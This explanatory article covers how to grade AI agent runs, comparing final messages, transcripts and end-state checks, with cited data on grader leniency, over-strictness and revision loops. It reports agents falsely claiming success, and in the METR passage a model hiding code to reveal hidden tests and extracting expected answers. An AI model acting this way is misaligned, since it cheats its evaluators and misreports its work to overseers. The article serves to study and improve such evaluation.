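Anthropic divides an agent's record into the transcript and the outcome. The transcript contains everything that happened during the run, including messages, tool calls and their results. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent might finish by writing "Your flight has been booked", which is only a claim. The transcript shows whether the agent called the booking tool and what the tool returned. The test should check the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database.

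Agents that fail often claim to have succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark that compares the final database with the state the task required. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in the closing message of 616 of them (36%). In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents controlled robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed runs and Codex in 70.9%. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), 35 of 45 failed runs ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent stated that every requirement had been verified.

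Some of these claims rest on real but incomplete work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch, in another copy of the repository.

### One run and three graders

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's agent to move her from Friday's flight to one on Saturday morning and to tell her how early she must be at the airport. The airline requires the agent to verify a passenger's identity before changing a booking. In this run, the agent takes four steps.

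1. It looks up the booking without verifying her identity.
2. It searches Saturday's flights and finds one at 9:15, with a change fee of £45.
3. It submits the change, and the tool returns "request accepted".
4. It writes to the passenger: "You're now on the 9:15 flight on Saturday. The change fee was £40."

A minute later, the bank declines the passenger's card, and the database still lists her on Friday's flight. Three graders check the run. All of them have her request and the airline's rules, but they receive different records.

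| Error | Final message | Transcript | Transcript and end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't answer the question about the airport. | can detect | can detect | can detect |
| The message gives the wrong fee. | cannot | can detect | can detect |
| The agent skipped the identity check. | cannot | can detect | can detect |
| The passenger is still booked on Friday's flight. | cannot | cannot | can detect |

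The transcript would be the same if the bank had accepted the card, so no grader can find the last error from the transcript alone. A program that only looked up the booking would find that error but miss the other three.

*Incident-Arena* (2026) produced a similar situation on purpose. An agent had to repair a database while an outside process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault after a test write succeeded in the moment before the fault returned. A grader with only the transcript would have found a successful test, but checks of the end state failed all 11 runs.

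*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared a grader given only the request and final reply with one given every step. The test used 100 correct runs of a scripted customer-support desk and 300 runs with one inserted fault each. The same 14-billion-parameter model graded every run both ways, but when it had every step, its instructions also included checking each step.

Four of the six kinds of fault, including a refund issued without the required eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. When the model saw only the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When it saw every step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

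Even with the full transcript, the model flagged only 18% of cases where the fault was an invented promise at the end of the reply, so a developer may need a separate criterion for the final message. A check of the end state would have missed even more faults, because 175 of the 300 left the correct refund or escalation in place. These were scripted runs with artificial faults, and real agents make a different mix of mistakes.

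### Graders of web agents compared with people

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares the Universal Verifier, a grader built at Microsoft Research, with two earlier graders on real agent runs. It grades agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. An outsider can't query a shop's or an airline's database, so screenshots had to serve as evidence of the end state.

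| Grader | Screenshots | Log of actions | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | all, or the last 30 of a long run | no | yes |
| WebJudge | the most relevant to the task | yes | no |
| Universal Verifier | the most relevant to each criterion | yes | yes |

The Universal Verifier first writes a rubric from the task alone. In an early version, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and it tended to produce criteria that the agent had already met. The verifier then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant. It scores the run against the rubric using the action log, then again with the screenshots, which take precedence over anything the agent claims. It also checks for side effects the user didn't request, such as an item left in the shopping cart when the user only wanted to compare delivery times. Finally, it decides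 whether the user's goal was met.

All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, and annotators from an outside company, Browserbase, labelled another 106.

| Grader and model | False passes, 140 runs | False fails, 140 runs | False passes, 106 runs | False fails, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
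| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

False passes are shown as a share of bad runs, and false fails as a share of good ones. The Universal Verifier accepted very few bad runs but rejected almost a third of the good ones.

Giving the earlier graders a newer model made them stricter, which reduced false passes and increased false fails. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, but another of their experiments only partly supports this. Running on GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier passed 36% of the bad runs in the set of 140 and failed 12% of the good ones. WebVoyager, with the same model, passed 45% of the bad runs and failed 24% of the good ones. The design therefore reduced both kinds of error, but bringing false passes close to zero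 also required a stronger model.

Rosset and colleagues used the 140 runs to develop the verifier, so its 1% rate of false passes is probably too low. The Browserbase annotators judged each run before and after they saw the verifier's verdict, and the table uses the later judgements, which the verdict may have influenced. Measured against the earlier judgements, the verifier passed 5% of bad runs and failed 62% of good runs.

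The annotators changed 34 judgements about whether a run had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. Some changes were clearly right. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the correct filters but chose a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results. An annotator had initially trusted the run because the method looked sound. But people may also defer to a detailed explanation, so the true rate of false fails could well lie between the two figures.

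#### Twelve graders and 1,302 runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) covered more agents and tasks. Experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks, and the researchers tested 12 model graders against those labels. No grader had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one passed were bad.

Precision, the share of passed runs that are good, is a different measure from the share of bad runs that a grader passes. The best grader, GPT-4o with the text of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and passed 83.1% of the good runs. The published success rates imply that about 295 of the 1,106 test runs were good, so the grader passed about 245 good runs and about 106 of the 811 bad ones, or 13%. Because there were far more bad runs than good ones, a developer who trained a new agent on the passed runs would be using a training set in which about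 30% of the runs were failures.

The benchmarks' own programs made the opposite mistake of rejecting good runs. Of the runs they passed, 83.8% were good, but they passed only 55.9% of all the good runs. One program required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park correctly.

Lù and colleagues also varied the input to a smaller grader, GPT-4o mini, though it always received the agent's actions and reasoning. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and the number of good runs.

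| Evidence of the final page | Good runs passed | Bad runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 17% |
| Screenshot | 78.3% | 16% |
| Page text | 86.1% | 20% |
| Screenshot and page text | 81.7% | 18% |

The final page helped this grader recognise good runs but hardly changed how many bad ones it accepted. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted it. The differences are small and the model is old and weak, so this is limited evidence against giving graders more of the record. But it shows that a grader can pass a failed run even when given evidence of the failure.

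The human labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 of the runs that these experts had marked as successful and judged 8 to be failures under their own guidelines.

### When the grader believes the agent

A transcript contains both tool results, which are evidence of what happened, and the agent's own explanations, which may be wrong. Lù and colleagues found that graders often accepted the explanations. In one task, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it had chosen the right one, and the grader agreed. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then said it had succeeded. The grader repeated the claim in its justification.

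Other false passes came from overlooked details in the request. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only added it to the cart, but the grader wrote that the agent had purchased it.

Advani measured how well five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, could separate false claims of success from true ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a grader gives a randomly chosen false claim a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no grader scored above 0.65 under any prompt, even when given the full task specification. Graders rated runs containing confident phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to complete on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had completed the task.

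Believing the agent's words is probably only part of the explanation. In one version of the test, Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the user's requests and the tool results, and the graders still didn't exceed 0.65. They seem to have had trouble working out from a series of tool results whether the final database was correct, which is a good reason to check the database directly.

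A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. Unlike the model graders, it had the advantage of training on labelled runs from the same benchmark. Advani recommends using this kind of detector to choose which runs to review, not to give final verdicts.

Withholding the agent's account from the grader can help when the remaining evidence is clear. In *RUIBench*, a fresh grader saw only the final camera frames the agent had received. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents therefore had enough evidence to detect many of their failures, but they claimed success anyway, often without looking again.

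Removing the transcript would hide errors such as the skipped identity check. The Universal Verifier keeps the transcript but gives screenshots priority. *Agent World Model* (2026) gives its grader the transcript and the results of a program that inspects the database. The grader's instructions allow a verdict of "completed" only if the transcript shows success and the database confirms it.

### The cost of long records

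A long run may contain dozens of screenshots, with the decisive one somewhere in the middle. Rosset and colleagues argue that a grader easily overlooks it when given every screenshot in one prompt, and may never receive it when given only the last few. They instead rate each screenshot separately. This took 65 model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, though most of the calls could run at the same time.

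A program that can read the end state is much cheaper to run than a grading model and can detect errors that are almost invisible on a screen. *OpenComputer* (2026) gives the example of an agent that types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. The screenshot looks nearly right, but a program that reads the file finds the error. However, someone has to write such a check for each kind of task and make it flexible enough to accept every correct result.

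It makes sense to run the checking program first and send only the runs that pass to a model grader, which can then check the transcript for broken rules and the final message for false statements. This leaves the model grader fewer runs to grade, but a good run that the program rejects by mistake gets no second check.

### A correct result reached the wrong way

Anthropic generally recommends grading what an agent produced instead of the path it took, because agents often find valid methods that the test's designers didn't expect. Even checking the result can be too rigid. On a flight-booking task from tau2-bench, Opus 4.5 found a better solution for the customer through a loophole in the airline's policy, but failed the test as written.

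How an agent reaches a result matters when the task forbids certain methods. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations, such as a skipped policy check, in between 27% and 78% of the runs that the older tau-bench had counted as successes.

METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models, found in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it treated cheating. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as trying to exploit a bug in the test environment or to use a strategy that the task disallows. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

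| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. A grader that checked only whether the final submission passed the tests would have counted successful cheating as a pass. The 11.3-hour estimate also depends on METR detecting the cheating, since any successful cheating it missed would still count in the model's favour.

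## Feedback on 366 incorrect programs: graders that rarely say fail

A grader can pass almost everything even when it has a narrow question and the evidence to answer it. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency on feedback that explains to beginners why their programs don't work.

High-school students wrote the 366 incorrect Python programs for 69 assignments. Each of 14 models received a student's program, the problem description and the test cases, then corrected the program with as few changes as possible and wrote feedback on particular lines. Each model then graded the feedback from all 14, including its own. The grader received the problem, the student's program, its test results, the corrected version and the feedback. It had to list the student's mistakes and then classify each item of feedback as valid or invalid.

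Human experts labelled every item from six of the generators, about 6,000 in all. They counted an item as invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or described code that wasn't in the program. By this standard, the share of valid items ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus.

Most of the graders recognised more than 96% of the valid items but less than 25% of the invalid ones. If a grader with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 received 800 good outputs and 200 bad ones, it would pass 768 of the good outputs and 150 of the bad ones.

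| | 800 good outputs | 200 bad outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 768 | 150 | 918 |
| Failed | 32 | 50 | 82 |

Of the 918 outputs that pass, 16.3% are bad, compared with 20% before grading. In the study itself, about 7.5% of the items were invalid, and the same grader would have reduced that share to about 6%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate of the 14 graders, 53.5%, but also the lowest true positive rate, 83.8%. The graders are all models from 2025 or earlier, and the study covers only one task.

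Grading the feedback was difficult partly because an item usually contains both a diagnosis and a suggested repair. Jain and colleagues point out that one can be right and the other wrong, yet the grader had to give a single verdict on both. The prompt may also have encouraged leniency, because it described the feedback as a teaching assistant's work and the item printed from its one worked example is valid. The researchers didn't test other wordings.

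### A veto by four of the fourteen

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of a generator's feedback is valid, so they judged each method by its largest error on the six labelled generators. For a single grader, that error was 17.6 percentage points. The grader estimated that 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback was valid, when the true figure was 92.8%.

A majority vote, in which an item needs eight passes out of 14, was off by as much as 14.8 points. Passing every item unread would have been off by at most 13.5. The majority vote did worse because it in effect counted missing verdicts as fails, and 9.7% of verdicts were missing. The program couldn't match these verdicts to an item because the grader had misquoted the feedback, written the line number in another format or invented a label such as "partially valid". After repairs reduced the missing share to 3.5%, the majority vote's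 largest error fell to 4.8 points.

The researchers then tried a veto, under which an item fails if at least four graders fail it. With a full set of verdicts, this is the same as requiring 11 passes. But a missing verdict doesn't count against the item under the veto, so it worked about equally well before and after the repairs. Its largest error on the repaired data was 2.8 points. It had a TPR of 95.5% and a TNR of 30.9%, compared with a TNR of 19.2% for the majority vote.

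The next table applies these rates to the same 1,000 outputs.

| Grader | Good outputs failed | Bad outputs passed | Bad outputs among the passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical single grader | 32 | 150 | 16.3% |
| Veto by four of 14 | 36 | 138 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 130 | 93 | 12.2% |

The veto estimates a pass rate well because its false passes and false fails roughly cancel out when most outputs are good, but it still passes more than two-thirds of the bad ones. A lower threshold would catch more, but not all, because the graders' errors overlap. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 graders, so even letting any single grader veto an item would have caught less than three-quarters of them. That rule could also have rejected up to 42% of the valid items, since only 58% had a pass from every grader.

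The veto requires 14 grading calls per output and enough human labels to choose the threshold. Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of four using the same six generators on which they report the 2.8-point error, so the error on a new generator could be larger. In a separate comparison on held-out generators, without the repairs, the error was 4.4 points.

### Fitting the graders' error rates

Their other method estimates how lenient each grader is and corrects for it. It applies the pass-rate formula from the first section to every pair of generator and grader. With 14 generators and 14 graders, there are 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns: each generator's true share of valid feedback, and each grader's TPR and TNR. A regression fits these unknowns to the observed pass rates.

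A grader's pass rate alone doesn't show how many items are valid. A grader might pass 94% of the items because 94% are valid and it makes no mistakes. It would also pass about 94% if 90% were valid and it passed 96% of the valid items (TPR) but failed only 25% of the invalid ones (TNR). Without human labels, the regression was off by up to 15.8 points.

Jain and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from values known from human labels. An error in a grader's TNR counted ten times as much as one in its TPR, and an error in a generator's share of valid feedback counted twice as much. The regression matched the best veto with one labelled generator, and with five, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. That average isn't strictly comparable with the veto's largest error over six generators, but they report that with four or more labelled generators, the regression had a lower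 error than the best vote even for the worst choice of generators to label.

Labelling each generator's feedback took about 40 hours of human work, and all 14 graders have to grade any new generator's feedback. The regression also assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every generator, which the veto's results suggest is only roughly true. At its average error rates, the veto would have overestimated GPT-4's share of valid feedback by about 5.4 points, but its largest error on any generator was 2.8 points.

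The regression corrects the percentage but doesn't identify the invalid items, so it can't help a teacher who wants to send students only the valid ones.

### Telling a grader that it may fail an output

An obvious remedy for leniency is to tell the grader explicitly that it may fail an output. The instructions can include a fail verdict, allow "Unknown" when evidence is missing, require strictness, or set a default verdict.

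#### A fail verdict

The prompt in *Beyond Consensus* already allowed graders to answer "invalid" on every item and warned them that the feedback might be invalid, yet most of them still missed over three-quarters of the invalid items. Permission alone was clearly not enough, but it may have helped a little, as Jain and colleagues didn't test a prompt without it.

#### "Unknown" for missing evidence

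Anthropic bases its advice to let a grader answer "Unknown" on practical experience and reports no controlled test. The advice makes sense for a grader that lacks the source record, but it doesn't help when a grader is confident and wrong. A grader might also answer "Unknown" on difficult cases it could have graded, which would leave more work for people.

The developer must then decide how to count a missing verdict. In *Beyond Consensus*, verdicts were missing mostly because of formatting problems, and counting them as fails made the majority vote much less accurate. In *UDHRBench*, an internal safety filter often made the grader Fanar refuse to judge a response, disproportionately when the response really was a violation. Counting those refusals as passes would let through some of the worst outputs, and leaving them out would remove many of the violations needed to test the grader.

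#### A demand for strictness

Li and colleagues mention an examiner model that marked leniently until it was instructed to be stricter. The original study, *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo play the patient, the doctor and the examiner in four practice paediatrics exams, then compared the examiner's marks with clinicians' marks. This is very weak evidence because the study used only four scenarios and an old model.

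*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) provides better evidence that graders respond to such instructions. It gave four graders a strict rubric and a lenient one for the same items. Between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the grader, and at least 99% of the changes were from "unsafe" under the strict rubric to "safe" under the lenient one. The graders followed the rubric's threshold, but this doesn't show which threshold gives more accurate verdicts.

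Adding detail to a prompt can also make a grader stricter. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared a basic prompt with short and long versions that added context. The last two columns below are calculated from the published number of errors and the share that were lenient.

| Prompt | Accuracy | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.6% | 330 | 76 |
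| Short added context | 96.8% | 283 | 103 |
| Long added context | 96.0% | 249 | 226 |

The long version removed 81 false passes and added 150 false fails. Most of the new false fails were on easy items, where graders with the basic prompt had been right about 98% of the time. Overall accuracy barely changed.

MA-Bench, the military planning benchmark, provides the most direct test of strictness. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had GPT-5.6 grade the same items under strict rules and under a softened version of them, and had three other graders use the strict rules. They compared the grades with the majority view of four human planners on 164 items. The counts below follow from the published agreement rates and F1 scores.

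| Grader and rules | Failed, of the 108 items the planners failed | Passed, of the 56 items the planners passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, strict | 83 (77%) | 45 (80%) |
| GPT-5.6, softened | 74 (69%) | 46 (82%) |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 70 (65%) | 45 (80%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, strict | 78 (72%) | 41 (73%) |
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 57 (53%) | 49 (88%) |

For GPT-5.6, the strict rules produced nine more correct fails and only one more incorrect fail. This is an improvement, but the sample is small and the researchers also used it to choose the prompt. The choice of grader mattered more than the wording of the prompt. With the same strict rules, Claude Opus 5 failed 26 fewer of the 108 items than GPT-5.6.

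These comparisons show that telling a grader to be strict usually changes its threshold, but their results conflict on whether its verdicts improve. The advice to offer a fail verdict or an "Unknown" verdict is still based mainly on practical experience.

#### A default verdict

In MA-Bench, the grader must fail a planning brief on any criterion it doesn't clearly meet, with no credit for partial or hedged answers. But the grader returns only a list of failed criteria, each with quoted evidence and a reason, and the program passes every criterion not on the list. A brief therefore also passes any criterion the grader overlooks, which is a real risk because the grader applies up to 170 criteria in one call.

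Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues guard against this by rejecting malformed replies and asking the grader again. The shortest list they accepted had 13 failures. The check protects against a reply that breaks off early, but not against a grader that omits one criterion.

The same default makes grading harsh when a criterion describes a mistake, because "pass" then means the mistake is present. The grader has to list every mistake the brief avoided, and if it forgets one, the program records a mistake the brief never made. On 22 items about critical mistakes, the planners' majority found the mistake in 2 and GPT-5.6 found it in 10. The researchers blame the confusing meaning of "pass", which also gave the planners trouble. The default may also have contributed, but they didn't test this.

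### Reviewers that reject correct code

A grader can also be much too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models as graders on more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct program and one buggy one. Each model read the task description and one program, then judged whether the program met the requirement without running any tests.

The shortest prompt required only a yes or no. A second also required a brief explanation. The longest required a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table gives the results for HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks. In each cell, the first figure is the share of correct programs that the grader rejected (false fails), and the second is the share of buggy programs that it accepted (false passes).

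| Grader | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

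Switching GPT-4o from the shortest prompt to the longest removed 4 false passes and added 77 false fails. On MBPP, a larger set of tasks, the same change raised false fails from 184 to 451 and reduced false passes from 19 to almost none. Small differences in the table may be noise. When Jin and Chen later repeated the longest prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model rejected 46% of the correct programs instead of 36%.

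The longest prompt produced fewer passes with all five models, perhaps because a request for a repair suggests that something is broken. This prompt required extra work only after a "no", so graders that simply avoided work should have given more passes.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 rejections of correct programs by reason. The grader claimed a logic error in 48% of them, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. It added a requirement that wasn't in the task in 14%, claimed a boundary mistake (such as using < where ≤ was needed) in 13%, and misread the task in 12%. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of the rejections may be fair, since a short task description can allow more than one reading and the "correct" program follows only one.

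This study and *Beyond Consensus* both included GPT-4o, but graders in *Beyond Consensus* typically accepted most of the bad outputs. A grader's leniency therefore depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model. Jin and Chen's programs also contained definite bugs, many of them planted, while the invalid feedback came from capable models and was probably more plausible.

#### Evidence for a rejection

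To reduce false fails, Jin and Chen checked the grader's rejections against its repairs. When a grader rejected a program and offered a corrected one, their system ran both on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the repair changed nothing or broke something, the system overturned the rejection. If the original failed and the repair passed, it kept the rejection. If both failed, the grader could try again up to twice.

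Averaged over the five models, false fails fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. False passes rose for some models, by at most 2.5 percentage points. But the system had access to the benchmark's own tests. A developer with tests that good could run them and would need a model's opinion much less.

Jin and Chen's other suggestion doesn't require tests. They propose that the grader quote the requirement the program appears to break and give an input that produces a wrong result, so that a person or another program can check the complaint. They didn't measure how much this would help.

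#### False alarms when failures are rare

When nearly all outputs are good, even a low rate of false fails can make most of a grader's alarms false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are bad, and a grader catches all of them but also fails 1% of the good ones. It then fails 1,099 outputs, of which 999 are good.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, an educational AI company that runs 21 graders in production. Real failures had become so rare that a false-alarm rate of 1% overwhelmed the analysts who reviewed the flagged outputs. The company softened its prompts so that the graders reported fewer borderline cases. To check that the graders hadn't become too lenient, it kept a set of severe failures that every version must catch.

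For critical cases, MagicSchool uses a panel of graders that stops at the first pass, so an output fails only if every grader fails it. The veto in *Beyond Consensus* works the opposite way, failing an output if at least four of 14 graders fail it. The veto suits a task where bad outputs are fairly common and each one does harm, while MagicSchool's rule suits a product whose outputs are nearly all acceptable. Because most outputs pass on the first call, MagicSchool's panel needs few more calls than a single grader would.

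### What each default costs

Suppose a grader is unsure about 100 of 1,000 outputs, and 60 of those 100 are good and 40 are bad. The table shows what happens to them under each default, assuming that a person who reads an output always judges it correctly.

| Default when the grader is unsure | Added false passes | Added false fails | Outputs for a person to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass unless there is a clear fault | 40 | 0 | 0 |
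| Fail unless the output clearly meets the criterion | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Return "Unknown" and send the output to a person | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If a person reviews every fail, the second default creates as much work as the third, and all the confident fails come on top.

A default affects only the outputs the grader is unsure about. Suppose that of the other 900 outputs, 740 are good and 160 are bad, and the grader judges them with the typical rates from *Beyond Consensus*. It then passes 120 of the bad outputs, whichever default the developer chooses.

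A developer can test a grader for both false fails and false passes before relying on it. Anthropic recommends creating a known working solution for each task and confirming that it passes every grader, which exposes some false fails. MagicSchool's set of severe failures exposes some false passes, but only those involving faults that someone has already found.

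## When a system revises its work on a grader's report

A grader that rejects a good output usually just wastes some time. It can do more damage if a program sends its report back to the generator, which then revises the output before anyone reads it. Kumar and colleagues, who had compared one grader with and without the source, also tested such a loop.

### One round of revision

The main experiment used IFEval, a set of instructions containing constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses to instructions with 1,664 constraints in total. The responses met 84% of the constraints. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the responses, and each model then revised its own work with access to both the grader's report and the original instruction.

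A program then checked the constraints again. Kumar and colleagues didn't use a second grader for this, because one that shared the first grader's errors would count them as improvements. In the table, the figures marked "about" follow from the published net changes.

| What the model received | Constraints fixed | Constraints broken | Constraints met afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a request to revise | 98 | 56 | 87% |
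| Report from a grader without the instruction | 90 | 331 | 70% |
| Report from a grader with the instruction | about 127 | 64 | 88% |
| The same, but listing only the constraints at fault | about 93 | 78 | 85% |
| Perfect list of faults from the checking program | about 111 | 13 | 90% |

When the models revised using the report from the grader without the instruction, they fixed about as many constraints as when they were asked to revise with no report. But they broke six times as many, nearly a quarter of the constraints they had originally met.

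### How a false complaint breaks correct work

The grader had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken constraints. Its report did not include the other 146, which the models broke while editing something else.

Suppose a user asks for a reply of under 100 words with no capital letters, and the model writes one. A grader that is given only the reply, without the user's request, may report that it lacks capitals and detail. If the model then adds both, it will break the rule against capitals and may exceed the word limit.

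The models often acted on false complaints, even though they could have checked each one against the instruction. Larger models might resist more of them, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test this. Much of the damage probably came from heavy editing in general, since a satisfied constraint that the grader had wrongly flagged was only 1.3 times as likely to break as one it hadn't mentioned.

Access to the instruction didn't make the grader's complaints reliable. In a later test on 300 of the responses, it wrongly flagged 52% of the satisfied constraints. On the full set, its reports improved the result by only 1.3 percentage points more than the bare request did. On the smaller set, they improved it by slightly less than the bare request did. When the researchers asked the grader whether the response satisfied every constraint, instead of whether it was good, its rate of false complaints fell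 from 55% to 41%, but the revisions were no better.

Kumar and colleagues also limited how much of the report the model could act on. When the model received only the grader's most severe complaint, without the instruction, the loss shrank from 10.1 points to 3.8. Replacing the informed grader's report with a score from 1 to 5 produced a gain of 3.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the bare request, perhaps because a score doesn't identify anything to fix.

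### Three rounds

Kumar and colleagues repeated the cycle of grading and revision on the same 300 responses. When the reports came from the grader without the instruction, the share of satisfied constraints fell from 0.851 to 0.731 after one round, 0.706 after two and 0.683 after three. Most of the drop came in the first round, and later rounds did not reverse it.

With reports from the informed grader, the share rose to about 0.926 after three rounds, close to the 0.931 that the models reached with a perfect list. The bare request gave about 0.910 after one round and 0.899 after three, so repeating it did not help. But the informed grader's advantage depended on running it three times per response and combining the results. With only one run, the share ended at 0.874, below the bare request.

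### A grader that sees the request but not the rules

Few developers would give a grader only the response. More often, the grader also sees the user's message but not the system prompt, which contains the developer's rules on format and length. To imitate this, Kumar and colleagues had a model remove those rules from each instruction and gave the grader the rest.

The grader's reports led the models to break 66 constraints and fix 28 across the 300 responses, which lowered the share satisfied by 8.0 points. Two repeats gave losses of 8.0 and 8.4 points. A grader can therefore make responses much worse even when it is given the user's request. An incomplete list of constraints was much better than none. In a separate test, a grader given a random 63% of the constraints produced a gain of 4.2 points, compared with 4.8 for one given all of them.

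### Question answering and arithmetic

The researchers repeated the one-round experiment on 300 general-knowledge questions from HaluEval and 300 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, with Llama-3.1-8B revising its answers. The uninformed grader saw the question and answer but not the source text for HaluEval, and the worked solution but not the problem for GSM8K.

| Share correct | Instructions | Questions | Arithmetic |
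|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After a bare request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After a report from Gemini without the source or task | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After a report from Gemini with it | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After a perfect report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On arithmetic, the bare request did the most damage: the model changed 69 of its 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the model having nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, whereas it could reread an instruction to find a constraint it had missed. A request to revise therefore mainly prompted it to change a correct answer. On the questions, the bare request and the uninformed grader did about equally badly.

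Giving Gemini the source or the problem didn't reliably help either. The gain on the questions could be due to chance. On arithmetic, the model corrected 23 wrong solutions after reading Gemini's reports but made 29 correct ones wrong, and only about a fifth of the errors Gemini reported were real.

A second grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, did better. When it had the missing material, its reports raised the share of correct outputs by 7.1 points on instructions, 15.7 on questions and 5.7 on arithmetic. Without the material, its reports lowered the share by 9.2, 7.3 and 3.7 points respectively, though the drop on arithmetic could be chance. In two further runs, every change went in the same direction as in the first. The harm from an uninformed grader is therefore better established than the benefit from an informed one, which depends on the grader.

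A developer who uses such a loop should keep the original output and compare the revision with it, preferably using a program or another check that had no part in the revision. A person who sees only the final version cannot tell that an earlier one was correct.

### False passes in training data

When a grader passes a faulty output, the system sends it to the next step without revising it. If the grader is filtering training data, the next step is training another model.

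*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft built the small web agent whose runs Rosset and colleagues later graded. Other agents attempted tasks on real websites, and model graders selected the attempts they judged successful. This produced 145,000 runs for training, at about $1 per verified run. In a check, the graders agreed with people on 83.3% of runs, with a false-positive rate of 16.7% and a false-negative rate of 18.4%.

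As with AgentRewardBench, such error rates do more damage when most of the candidates are bad. On one set of flight-booking tasks, 16% of the attempts finished and the graders accepted only 3%, so most of the finished runs were probably failures. Suppose 10 of 100 finished runs are good, and a grader passes 80% of good runs and 17% of bad ones. It selects 8 good runs and about 15 bad ones, so nearly two-thirds of the training examples are failures. *ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for testing agents, reports a similar result. In a test on 450 runs, a simple model grader passed 83% of the successful ones, but only 53% of the runs it passed had succeeded.

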